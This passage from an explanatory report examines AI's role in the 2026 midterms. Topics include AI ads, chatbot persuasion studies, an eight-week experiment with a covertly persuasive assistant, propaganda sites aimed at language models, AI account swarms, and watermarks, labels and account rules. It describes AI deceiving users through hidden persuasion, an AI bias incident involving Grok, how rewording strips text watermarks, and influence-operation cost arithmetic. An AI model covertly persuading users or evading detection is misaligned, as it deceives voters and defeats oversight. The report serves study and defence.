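Some ads are hard to call either true or false. A conservative group released videos in which an AI-generated Talarico read out posts from X. PolitiFact found that the posts were real, but Talarico had never read them aloud on camera. An older attack ad would have shown the text on screen while a narrator read it. AI let the group make Talarico himself appear to deliver the attack, so it changed what an ad can do as well as what it costs.

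### Bought reach

For campaigns at this level, making the ad was a small part of the expense. The 220 ads in the October count cost an average of $623,000 to run. If a conventional version cost $50,000 to produce and the AI version cost $1,000, spending the $49,000 saved on more airtime would raise the ad's views by about 8%. A city council candidate with $5,000 in total gains far more from AI, because they could not have made the $50,000 ad at all. But they can't buy much airtime either, so they depend on people sharing the video.

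Some of the AI-generated ads got free attention. Tuquero (2026), in *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims*, describes one that got millions of views online. News reports about the fakes also showed them to people who had never seen the originals. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) uses a mayoral campaign to argue that this kind of sharing happens mostly among a candidate's existing supporters. If so, free views are worth less to a campaign than paid ones, because it can aim paid ads at undecided voters.

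The Wesleyan figures cover only paid advertising. They exclude political channels that used AI to make money on YouTube, and videos that candidates, officials and ordinary users posted without paying for placement. In January, for example, Senator John Cornyn of Texas posted an AI-generated video of his rival Wesley Hunt as a "show dog". The video carried no disclosure (Texas Tribune, 2026). Nobody has a total for this unpaid reach, which is the part that ranking algorithms control.

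### Did the ads change votes?

Early commentators doubted that AI-generated ads had swayed voters in the midterms. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported for NPR that Republicans had lost heavily and that their strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use AI in ads. Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, won his race.

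Election results are poor evidence on this question, though. The party that bought nearly all the AI-generated ads lost, but it might have lost by more without them, and presidents' parties usually do badly in midterms. In the Texas primary, Cornyn and Hunt both lost to Paxton, so someone could argue either that the show-dog video hurt its target or that it backfired on its maker.

AI-generated ads add to persuasion only if they persuade more people than the conventional ads that the same money would have bought. Chen and colleagues estimated that YouTube ads cost $100 per persuaded voter. At that rate, $187 million would persuade 1.87 million people with ads of any kind. That figure is generous because it ignores rival ads and people who see the same ad many times. If AI made each view 10% more persuasive, the gain would be 187,000 people spread over every race in the country. If AI made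 views no more persuasive, it would help only by making ads cheaper to produce.

The little direct evidence on that comparison suggests the opposite. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that consumers were more likely to prefer ads made by people. But people can prefer an ad without voting for the candidate in it, and attack ads in particular can work on people who dislike them. Political strategists quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) consider AI-generated videos both persuasive and cheap, but strategists who sell such videos have a financial reason to think so.

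Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that voters who recognise an ad as AI-generated may still absorb the misinformation in it. He also expects some voters to stop believing anything. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports the same concern among other experts. Politicians have already tried to benefit from this doubt. In 2024, North Carolina's lieutenant governor, Mark Robinson, blamed AI when CNN reported offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum. A count of fakes would not include his claim or Trump's claim about the size of Harris's crowd.

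A campaign or a platform could measure the effect on votes directly by showing the AI version of an ad to some randomly chosen voters and a conventional version to others. In an evenly divided race, a one-point difference in vote share equals 0.02 standard deviations, so by the formula from the previous section, detecting it would take about 39,000 people in each group. Pollsters typically interview around 1,000 people, which is too few to detect a shift of a point or two, even if it decided a close race.

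### What the counts miss

Like the studies of flagged posts on X, these counts can miss the most convincing fakes. If fact-checkers recognise only one AI-generated item in five, the News Literacy Project's 6% would correspond to a true share of 30%. Nobody knows the real recognition rate, but it is probably lowest for text, which has no visual errors such as extra fingers or blurred fence bars. Tuquero notes that much of the viral misinformation in 2024 was text posts, and none of the four counts can show how many of those a language model wrote.

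The databases are also small. A few months before the 2024 election, a collection kept by researchers writing for Brookings and three others each held fewer than 100 examples. A Purdue team's database, which included posts by ordinary users, had just under 500 examples going back to 2017. The researchers describe even that as nowhere near representative. A database of that size can show that a technique exists, but not that it was rare.

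However, not every missing case weakens the argument for distribution. A fake that millions of people saw would probably have attracted the attention of a fact-checker, a journalist or the candidate it attacked. The fakes that went undetected are more likely to have had small audiences, at least on public platforms. A campaign of many small posts could still reach a large audience without any single post drawing attention.

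Private messages are a bigger gap in the evidence because outsiders can't search them. A trader in Jaipur told NPR in 2024 that friends had forwarded him AI-generated memes during India's election, and there is no way to know how many other people received them.

The reassuring counts are from 2024, and the models have also improved a great deal since then. At that time, making a convincing video of a candidate took skill, and most generators struggled with hands and lettering. The 2026 record includes material made with better tools, but it is mostly advertisements, which sponsors have to pay to show and people have learned to distrust. Neither year provides much evidence about models that talk to voters one at a time, because those conversations leave no public record for fact-checkers to find.

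## Can AI persuasion reach people without winning a place in the feed?

A chatbot can change someone's mind in a private conversation that no feed has ranked. In experiments, such conversations have shifted political opinions more than campaign advertisements usually do, but the researchers paid people to take part. When people chose their own topics over eight weeks, a chatbot that quietly argued for one side had about a tenth of the effect of a single open argument.

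Text messages, phone calls, paid advertisements and the web pages that chatbots cite also reach people without competing for a place among ordinary posts. Each depends on people other than those who rank the feed. Networks of AI-run accounts instead try to manipulate the ranking algorithm.

### Conversations that researchers paid for

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. In these, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues. The chatbots moved agreement by an average of 9.4 points on a 0-to-100 scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

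A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. So a group that gets residents to discuss the hospital with a chatbot may persuade a larger share of the people it reaches than it would with a post. However, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. The 2025 British experiments were unusually large, which made a difference of about 3 points easier to detect.

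In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) report experiments on chatbot persuasion around the presidential elections in the United States and Poland, the Canadian federal election, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. After three to five rounds of chat, people's preferences had shifted more than they usually do in response to political advertising. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, this held even for Trump and Harris supporters talking to a chatbot that argued for the other candidate. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so a real campaign might get a different result.

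About a third of the persuasive effect remained more than a month later in the election experiments, and 36% to 42% remained after a month in the British ones. Much less remained at the later British follow-up, after five to ten months.

### More claims, fewer of them true

The most persuasive chatbots in the 2025 British experiments made many checkable claims. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while adapting the argument to the individual never added more than 1 point. But the extra claims were less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

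The persuasion doesn't seem to come from the false claims. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it said more false things but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce another 20 arguments may run out of good ones. In the election experiments, Lin and colleagues found that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

Telling a model to pile up facts may not always make it more persuasive. In the later American experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, a very similar instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT-5 much less persuasive. The models almost never refused to argue for their assigned side, so the developers' safeguards did little to limit this kind of persuasion.

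Listeners in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 contest between AI and human experts were poor judges of accuracy. How strongly they felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05) to how much of what the partner said was false. The AI beat champion debaters by 4.6 points, but its lead over coached debaters disappeared once the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. A service might therefore make a chatbot less persuasive by limiting the length and speed of its replies, without having to judge whether each claim was true.

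Campaigns also want people to act, not only to change their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If the group attacking the mayor wanted signatures on a petition for her removal, it could gain a lot by talking to residents who already disliked her, without changing anyone's opinion, and a survey of attitudes would not detect the effect.

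All of these studies paid their participants. People in the 2025 British experiments could have left after two exchanges and still been paid, but they stayed for seven on average, so some must have found the conversation interesting. However, they had already agreed to take part in a study, which most voters never do. The researchers doubt that many people would sustain a demanding political discussion with an AI outside a survey.

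### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came much closer to everyday use. The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the chatbot, 3,160 people entered the experiment. Some used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

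The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments moved opinions by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the conversation moved them by 21 points.

There were few opportunities to bring up basic income, even though the researchers had picked it because it connects with jobs, money and AI. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the biased chatbot had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 40% had still never seen basic income mentioned, and it had come up in only about 3.4% of conversations.

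Scarcity is only part of the explanation. Adjusting for the people who never received the argument raises the estimate to just 0.068 SD. A typical hidden argument was also short, with 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is probably easier to ignore than a debate.

The tenfold gap between the open conversation and the hidden arguments probably overstates the difference in lasting effect. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, but many of the hidden arguments were already days or weeks old when their effect was measured. If the open conversation's effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the British experiments, it would be 0.13 to 0.15 SD after a month, about four times the hidden effect. Fading may also explain why the hidden effect was larger, at 0.099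 SD, among people whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the final survey. The researchers warn against treating that link as causal, because these people's own behaviour put them in the group.

People with the biased chatbot were slightly more likely to say it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, but their use didn't fall measurably during the study. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people but also make the bias more obvious.

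Even a change of 1 percentage point could matter, because among 10 million users it would be 100,000 people. At Chen and colleagues' estimate of $100 per persuaded voter, a campaign would have to spend $10 million on advertisements to persuade as many. The company that runs the assistant already has the audience, so it would pay almost nothing extra to reach it. But the plausible range for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues or in a prominent election. They also changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could train the model to be persuasive as well, which made some models more persuasive in the British experiments.

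### When the assistant chooses what people see

More than a billion people now use AI, nearly all of them outside paid research studies. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

For these users, the assistant chooses what information they see, much as a feed does. If a resident asks whether the mayor is a good manager, the assistant selects and orders a few facts from everything written about her, and the resident may never see the rest. The resident also usually gets a single answer, rather than the posts from different people that a feed would show.

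The developer controls this channel by deciding how the model is trained, what standing instructions it has and when it looks things up. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested whether its models would search the web when given more than 600 versions of questions about the US midterms. Without a search, a model can answer only from its training data, which may be older than the candidates' campaigns.

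An owner can also misuse that control, or lose it. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok started adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The bias was crude enough to notice easily. Subtler bias is harder for one user to see, but outsiders can look for it by sending an assistant the same questions every week and comparing the answers. A personalised feed is harder to check because every user sees a different one.

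Some voters ask chatbots directly for advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who wanted to keep a Republican, Spencer Pratt, from reaching the second round of a mayoral election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. She had asked for strategic advice, so this wasn't covert persuasion. But she was torn about the choice, and a small push can decide the vote of someone who is undecided.

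Requests for voting recommendations are rare. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* also found that people mostly wanted information, and wanted more of it close to elections.

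A small share of conversations can still involve a larger share of voters. If people each have ten conversations a week for eight weeks, or 80 in total, a rate of 0.51% gives about 0.4 election conversations per person, although a few enthusiasts would account for many of them. Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics tend to be the most engaged and that their opinions are hard to change. People who ask for help with an unfamiliar local race may be an exception, because they haven't decided yet.

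An assistant's factual errors can also mislead voters, even when its answers aren't meant to persuade them. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides that found basic errors at rates of up to 48%. Errors that favour neither side might not change who wins, but a wrong polling date could still cause someone to miss the vote.

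### Propaganda written for chatbots

Outsiders can try to influence an AI assistant through the text it processes. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe the "Pravda" network, a pro-Kremlin operation that copies articles across hundreds of web domains. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, which suggests that they are meant mainly for the software that collects text for language models.

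Such pages could influence answers in two ways. A developer might include them in the data for its next model, which could then repeat their claims without naming a source. Or an assistant might find a page during a web search and cite it within days of publication. The second route is easier for outsiders to observe and for developers to correct, since developers can exclude a site from searches without retraining the model.

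Huo reported fake local news sites in ChatGPT's answers but not in Google's, which suggests that the problem is real and that developers can reduce it. This doesn't establish how often an ordinary user encounters it. The Pravda network's design is evidence of what its operators want, but it doesn't show that they have achieved it.

The risk is probably highest in data voids, as with the hospital story before any newspaper covers it. If the group put the story on 20 websites, an assistant might treat the copies as 20 independent reports. An assistant that checked the city's website, or said it could find no reliable report, would do much less harm.

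Researchers could measure the problem by asking several assistants the questions voters actually ask and recording every site they cite. They would need to separate answers that repeat a site's claim from answers that cite the site to debunk it. They should also run the same questions through an ordinary search engine, to find out whether assistants make propaganda easier to come across than search does.

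Changing how X or Facebook ranks posts would do little about this route. Search ranking still matters, though, because a search system chooses which pages the assistant reads. As with posts in a feed, the pages are easy to generate, but the group still has to get them selected.

### Accounts that imitate a crowd

Schroeder and colleagues focus mainly on what they call malicious AI swarms. These are groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, remember earlier exchanges, vary their wording while pursuing a shared goal, and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. Unlike older networks of fake accounts, they don't need to repeat the same text or act at the same time.

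They argue that a swarm can make a minority opinion look popular. Residents who see apparently unconnected neighbours worrying about the hospital may conclude that the worry is widespread and adjust their own views. The accounts' likes and replies can also distort the algorithm's ranking. In that case, AI generates the apparent audience as well as the message, and so directly increases the message's distribution.

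Suppose a platform first shows a post to 200 real people, and eight of them (4%) like it. If 20 fake accounts also view and like the post, it has 28 likes from 220 viewers, or 12.7%, and looks about three times as popular as it is. The platform then shows it to 2,000 more real people, who also like it at a rate of 4%. Among these new viewers, the same 20 accounts would raise the rate only to about 5%. Fake engagement therefore helps most at the start, and a campaign needs more fake accounts to inflate the rate by the same amount as the audience grows.

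That calculation assumes that real people keep reacting at 4%. If a post's apparent popularity makes them more willing to like it, the fake likes bring in extra real ones. Platforms also don't count every account equally, and a platform that recognised the 20 accounts could ignore their likes. The outcome depends on how well the accounts pass as real people, and language models have made that easier.

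So far this is mostly a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, although their components are becoming more capable and easier to obtain. It distinguishes swarms from people using AI to write posts and from people centrally managing networks of invented personas, both of which already happen. Even simpler networks can be hard to verify, as in the dispute between Romania and TikTok over 25,000 accounts.

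A study of the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016 also gives some reason for doubt. Researchers found that 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and they found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues, who cite the study, attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of running accounts by hand, which AI could reduce. But the figures also fit an explanation based on demand, in which the material mainly reached people who already wanted it and better accounts would reach the same people.

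Researchers could use a closed social network, with volunteers and harmless topics, to separate AI accounts' effect on the ranking algorithm from their effect on what people think is popular. They could add AI accounts to some groups and not others, then compare how far posts travelled and what people believed about majority opinion. They could also hide the like counts from half the volunteers. If the accounts still increased a post's reach with the counts hidden, they would be influencing the ranking algorithm as well as the volunteers' impression of what was popular.

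Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms continuously look for unusual coordination, without judging whether the posts are true. But real grassroots movements can also look coordinated, and attackers can learn to imitate them. Platforms may also hesitate to act because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures they report. If platforms respond to fake accounts by giving more weight to follower counts and verification badges, celebrities and politicians will reach more people and ordinary residents will reach fewer.

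### Texts, calls and paid advertisements

Text messages reach people without being ranked by a feed algorithm. American campaigns send billions of them each election cycle, and some now reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. In India and Brazil, campaigns rely heavily on WhatsApp.

The sender needs a list of phone numbers and a way to deliver messages to them. Phone companies can block numbers and filter bulk messages, and regulators can punish illegal calls, as they did after calls in New Hampshire that imitated Biden's voice. Messaging apps can suspend accounts that contact many strangers. But WhatsApp can't read its users' encrypted messages, so it has to rely on signs such as how many people an account contacts and how often people report it.

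Delivery also doesn't guarantee a conversation. If people answered a political chatbot's texts as rarely as they answered Chen and colleagues' paid invitation on Meta, 10,000 texts would start fewer than 100 conversations. Forwarded messages may do better because they come from someone the reader knows. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only strangers and caution that AI's advantage may not hold against a trusted friend. A campaign could have a model write messages for supporters to send to their friends.

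Advertisers can pay for a place in the feed that a post would otherwise have to earn through ranking, as they did with AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms. The platform still decides which ads to accept and what sponsors must disclose. Paying doesn't avoid ranking completely, because platforms usually choose among ads by predicted response as well as price.

### Which routes would a change in ranking affect?

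A rule that ranked harmful posts lower would directly affect only the routes that pass through the feed.

| Route | Who controls access | Effect of a change in feed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated AI accounts | The platform, through ranking and account checks | Direct, though the accounts can adapt |
| Paid advertisements in a feed | The platform's advertising system and rules | Only if the change covers advertisements |
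| Conversations with an assistant | The assistant's developer | None directly |
| Web pages that assistants cite | Developers and search engines | None directly |
| Text messages and calls | Phone companies, messaging apps and regulators | None directly |

Content can also move between these routes. People on X call Grok into public arguments, and X can then rank its replies as posts. Someone who sees the hospital story in a feed may ask an assistant about it or forward it to a family group on WhatsApp. Ranking the story lower would prevent some of those questions and forwards, but it wouldn't change the assistant's answer to people who still ask.

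## What can be done at the model, the label and the account?

Some safety measures act before a post is ranked or while somebody is reading it. AI developers can refuse to write the post or mark it as AI-generated. Platforms can label it, remove the account that posted it, or stop paying that account. In the largest of the label experiments described below, telling readers that AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive. Measures aimed at accounts look more promising because they make posting more expensive, but there is little published evidence of how much they reduce the reach of these posts.

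Refusals, account removals and payment rules reduce the number of posts, while labels could reduce the chance that each view persuades someone. A watermark only gives a platform information to act on, so it does neither by itself.

### Refusals and bans

OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit covert influence operations in their usage rules and close the accounts of customers they catch running them. Unlike a social media platform, a developer can see one customer generating two hundred versions of the hospital story before the group spreads them across several sites. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts linked to five influence operations, and that its tools had not brought any of them a meaningfully larger audience. This was the company's own assessment and covers only the operations it noticed.

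Refusing a single request is harder, because its purpose is seldom clear. A request for a worried post from a nurse about a hospital closing could come from a propagandist, a novelist or an actual nurse, and the model may have no way to check whether anyone plans to close the hospital. In Chen, Kalla and Le's experiments, models almost never refused to argue for the side they were given. Refusing such requests would also block honest campaigners and students preparing for a debate.

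A group that loses its account can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own hardware because the developer has published its trained parameters. No company then sees the group's requests, and the group can retrain the model to stop refusing them.

Musser's cost formula suggests that this might slow the group down only a little. Suppose, as before, that generating a post costs $0.01 and checking it costs $0.11, and that 90% of the best commercial model's posts are usable. Each usable post then costs about 13 cents. If only 75% of an open-weight model's posts are usable, the cost rises to 16 cents, or about $27 more per 1,000 usable posts. Writing by hand, at 44 cents a post, would become cheaper only if the usable share fell below about 27%. Such a low share is unlikely because short posts about a hospital are easy to generate.

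Model refusals matter more where the generated material is itself deceptive, as with a cloned voice, or where good open-weight tools are scarce. They also matter in political conversations with an assistant, since its developer controls what it says and no feed is involved.

### Marks in text

A developer can also mark a model's output so that software can recognise it later. For text, the usual method is a statistical watermark. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) explains that each time the model chooses a word, the system uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then makes the green words slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green words.

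If half the vocabulary is green each time, unmarked text should be about half green. The strength of the evidence for a watermark is

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

where n is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) and g is the number of green ones. Suppose the watermark raises the green share to 65%. A 200-token text would contain 130 green tokens, which gives a z of 4.2, and unmarked text would score that high only about once in 90,000 times. A 60-token post would contain 39, which gives a z of 2.3, and about one unmarked post in 100 would score as high. A platform that used this cut-off on a million unmarked short posts would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them.

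InfoQ reports that watermark detection gets much worse below 60 tokens, roughly the length of a short social media post. Translating the text or having a second model reword it also weakens the watermark. Within a day of the August 2026 rollout, thousands of developers had bookmarked a free tool that automates this rewriting and strips marks from files. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave the watermark out.

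Investigators could recover some of the lost signal by testing a suspected network's posts together. Two hundred posts of 60 tokens make 12,000 tokens, so the combined z-score would be about 4.4 even if rewording had lowered the share of green tokens to 52%. This assumes that the posts don't keep repeating the same phrases and that the investigators have already guessed which accounts belong together.

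Developers differ in which text they watermark. Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since 2 August 2026, wherever customers use them, according to InfoQ. The watermark doesn't identify the customer, so it could show that Claude probably wrote the hospital story but not who asked for it. OpenAI is adding a watermark to text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. According to Southern's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026), business customers who reach OpenAI's models through their own software can choose whether to have a watermark. A campaign that generates posts in bulk would probably reach the models this way and leave the watermark off. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

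### Marks in pictures, and what platforms do with them

Pictures and videos can carry two kinds of mark. One is provenance data, which is attached to the file and records how it was made, including which AI tool was used. The main standard is C2PA, whose signed records are called Content Credentials. The other is an invisible watermark in the image itself, such as Google's SynthID.

Provenance data is easy to lose. A reporter for The Decoder right-clicked to save a clip from OpenAI's video generator Sora, and the copy had no provenance credentials (*ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*). Watermarks survive more handling, but the EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters, found that Google's detector missed an AI-generated image after someone photographed a screen showing it. Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped.

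Each company's detector recognises mainly that company's marks, so a fact-checker may have to try several. This is improving, since OpenAI now also uses Google's SynthID, and Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, lists Apple, Nvidia and ElevenLabs among Google's other partners. But in August 2026, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS found no dedicated public detector at seven of 13 AI providers, as reported in Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Only one of the other six providers' detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator.

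Even an intact mark helps ordinary users only if the platform reads it and displays a label. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and posted them on five platforms in early 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. An Indicator audit in October 2025 found labels on 169 of 516 posts.

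Some of the failures began with the generator. Meta, which helps run the C2PA standard, didn't seem to attach Content Credentials to images from its own website. Labelling worked when the generator attached credentials and the platform used them. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything in the audit that came from OpenAI's models.

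These results probably overstate how well the platforms label AI-generated content, because the reporter used well-known tools and wasn't trying to avoid a label. The group attacking the mayor could choose a generator that adds no marks. If users come to expect labels on AI-generated pictures, they may also mistake an unlabelled fake for a real photograph.

### Detecting images without a mark

Detectors that look for visual signs of AI don't need cooperation from a generator's developer, but they get worse as generators improve. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six of them on about 21,700 images from X. Half were AI-generated, according to Community Notes and the researchers' classification, and half were real pictures with misleading captions. Overall accuracy ranged from 58% to 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

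The table shows the share of AI-generated images that four of the detectors caught. The first two are specialised detectors, and the other two are general AI models that can interpret pictures.

| Detector | Early 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| B-Free | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.1% | 45.7% |

The detectors' rate of wrongly flagging real images stayed about the same, so greater caution alone doesn't explain why they missed more fakes. The most cautious detector, GPT-5-mini, caught 55% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 15% of the real images. If 50 of every 1,000 images in a feed were AI-generated, it would catch about 28 of them and wrongly flag about 143 real ones.

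Chrysidis and colleagues used the detectors without retraining them. A platform can keep retraining its own, and Meta's internal detector made far fewer errors in the company's own tests. No detector of this kind would catch a real photograph with a false caption.

### Do labels change what people believe?

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on 1,601 Americans. Each person read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told a third of the participants that an expert AI model had written the message, another third that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

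The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Almost 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but their opinions moved about as much as those of people who saw no label. The estimated difference was 0.11 points, with a plausible range from −1.73 to 1.96. A label could therefore have removed at most about 18% of the effect (1.73 / 9.74). The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

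This is good evidence about accurate arguments on unfamiliar policies, since the researchers had corrected any factual errors. It is weaker evidence about the hospital story, because knowing that something is AI-generated is a reason to doubt a photograph offered as proof, but not to reject a sound argument. The phrase "expert AI model" may also have made the source sound more reliable than a platform's label would.

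Other studies have found that labels affect how people judge a message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments labelled as AI-generated as less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a message don't reliably predict whether it changes their minds. They also cite a study in which people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. A label can therefore harm honest publishers without doing much to stop a persuasive argument.

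The design of the label matters too. The Dais' *Human or AI* tested several kinds of label on Canadians using an imitation of Facebook. Small labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing. A full-screen label that hid the post until the user dismissed it reduced exposure, though no platform used one. That label worked at least partly by keeping people from seeing the post, so it is closer to downranking than to a warning.

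### The EU's labelling duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that make AI tools to mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can identify them as AI-generated. Professional users of these tools must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters such as politics or health. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

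Tools already on the market in August had until 2 December to start marking their output (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). An amending law that took effect in July granted this extension and also delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. National authorities do most of the enforcement.

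If the mayor's city were in the EU, an agency that made the fake hospital photograph for a client would have to label it. The AI Act exempts personal, non-professional use, so a resident who made the same picture in a personal capacity and shared it on social media would not have to. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives deepfakes on social media as an example of such use. The image generator's maker would have to mark the file in both cases.

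According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a platform that only carries other people's content has no labelling duty under Article 50. The Commission "strongly encouraged" platforms to preserve marks and labels, and other EU law may require more of them. The Act therefore requires the mark but doesn't itself require platforms to show it to anyone, the step where Instagram did worst in Indicator's audit.

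The guidelines also exempt the makers of open-source model components, though a finished system built from them must comply. A voluntary code sets out how to meet the marking and labelling duties. In November, its signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI, TikTok or Midjourney (European Commission, 2026). Companies that haven't signed must still obey the law and may have to answer more questions about how they comply.

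An operation that hides who it is will probably ignore the duty to label. The law is more likely to change what advertisers, publishers and the larger AI companies do.

### Making accounts expensive

A model's output can't enter a feed until an account posts it. Account rules therefore sit between generation and distribution: they don't change what a model can write or how the ranking algorithm scores the posts that remain. They affect how many generated posts can compete. A simple formula shows how:

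cost per post = cost of content + (cost of an account / posts before removal)

Suppose an unchecked post costs 1 cent to generate and a fake account costs $1. If the account lasts 100 posts, each post costs 2 cents. If the platform removes it after five, each costs 21 cents. If an identity check also raises the price of an account to $20, each post costs $4.01, about nine times as much as a hand-written one cost before AI. The group would then spend about $4,000 on 1,000 posts, and might do better to buy advertisements, where the platform can check who is paying.

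The account prices are only illustrative, but the formula shows why speed matters so much. Removing a network after it has posted everything prevents none of its posts, just as a Community Note does little once most people have seen the post. Removal also has to last. *Meta’s Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation* (Čejková, 2026) describes an AI-generated news report on Facebook that announced the murder of a well-known Czech cardiologist and promoted a miracle cure. The post came down after fact-checkers flagged it, but the profile behind it was later active again and spreading conspiracy theories. In July 2024, Meta moved manipulated media from the list of content it removes to the list of content it labels. Removals can also hit real grassroots movements, because these may look coordinated too.

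Identity checks make replacement accounts harder to get if they establish who someone is. Twitter's blue check didn't establish this when a hoaxer used one to spread the false Pentagon story, because the company was selling the badge to subscribers. A campaign can also rent accounts from real people or hire the people themselves, as Virelox did with its hosts. Identity checks also create a problem for legitimate users, such as a nurse who may need to stay anonymous to warn the public about a real closure. Platforms could limit this problem by asking for identification only from accounts that post in bulk or reach very large audiences.

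A limit on posts per account does little without a limit on the number of accounts. With a cap of ten posts a day, one account would need 100 days to publish 1,000 posts, but 200 accounts could do it in a day with five posts each. The cap would also obstruct a newspaper or transport service that posts dozens of updates a day.

### Cutting the payment

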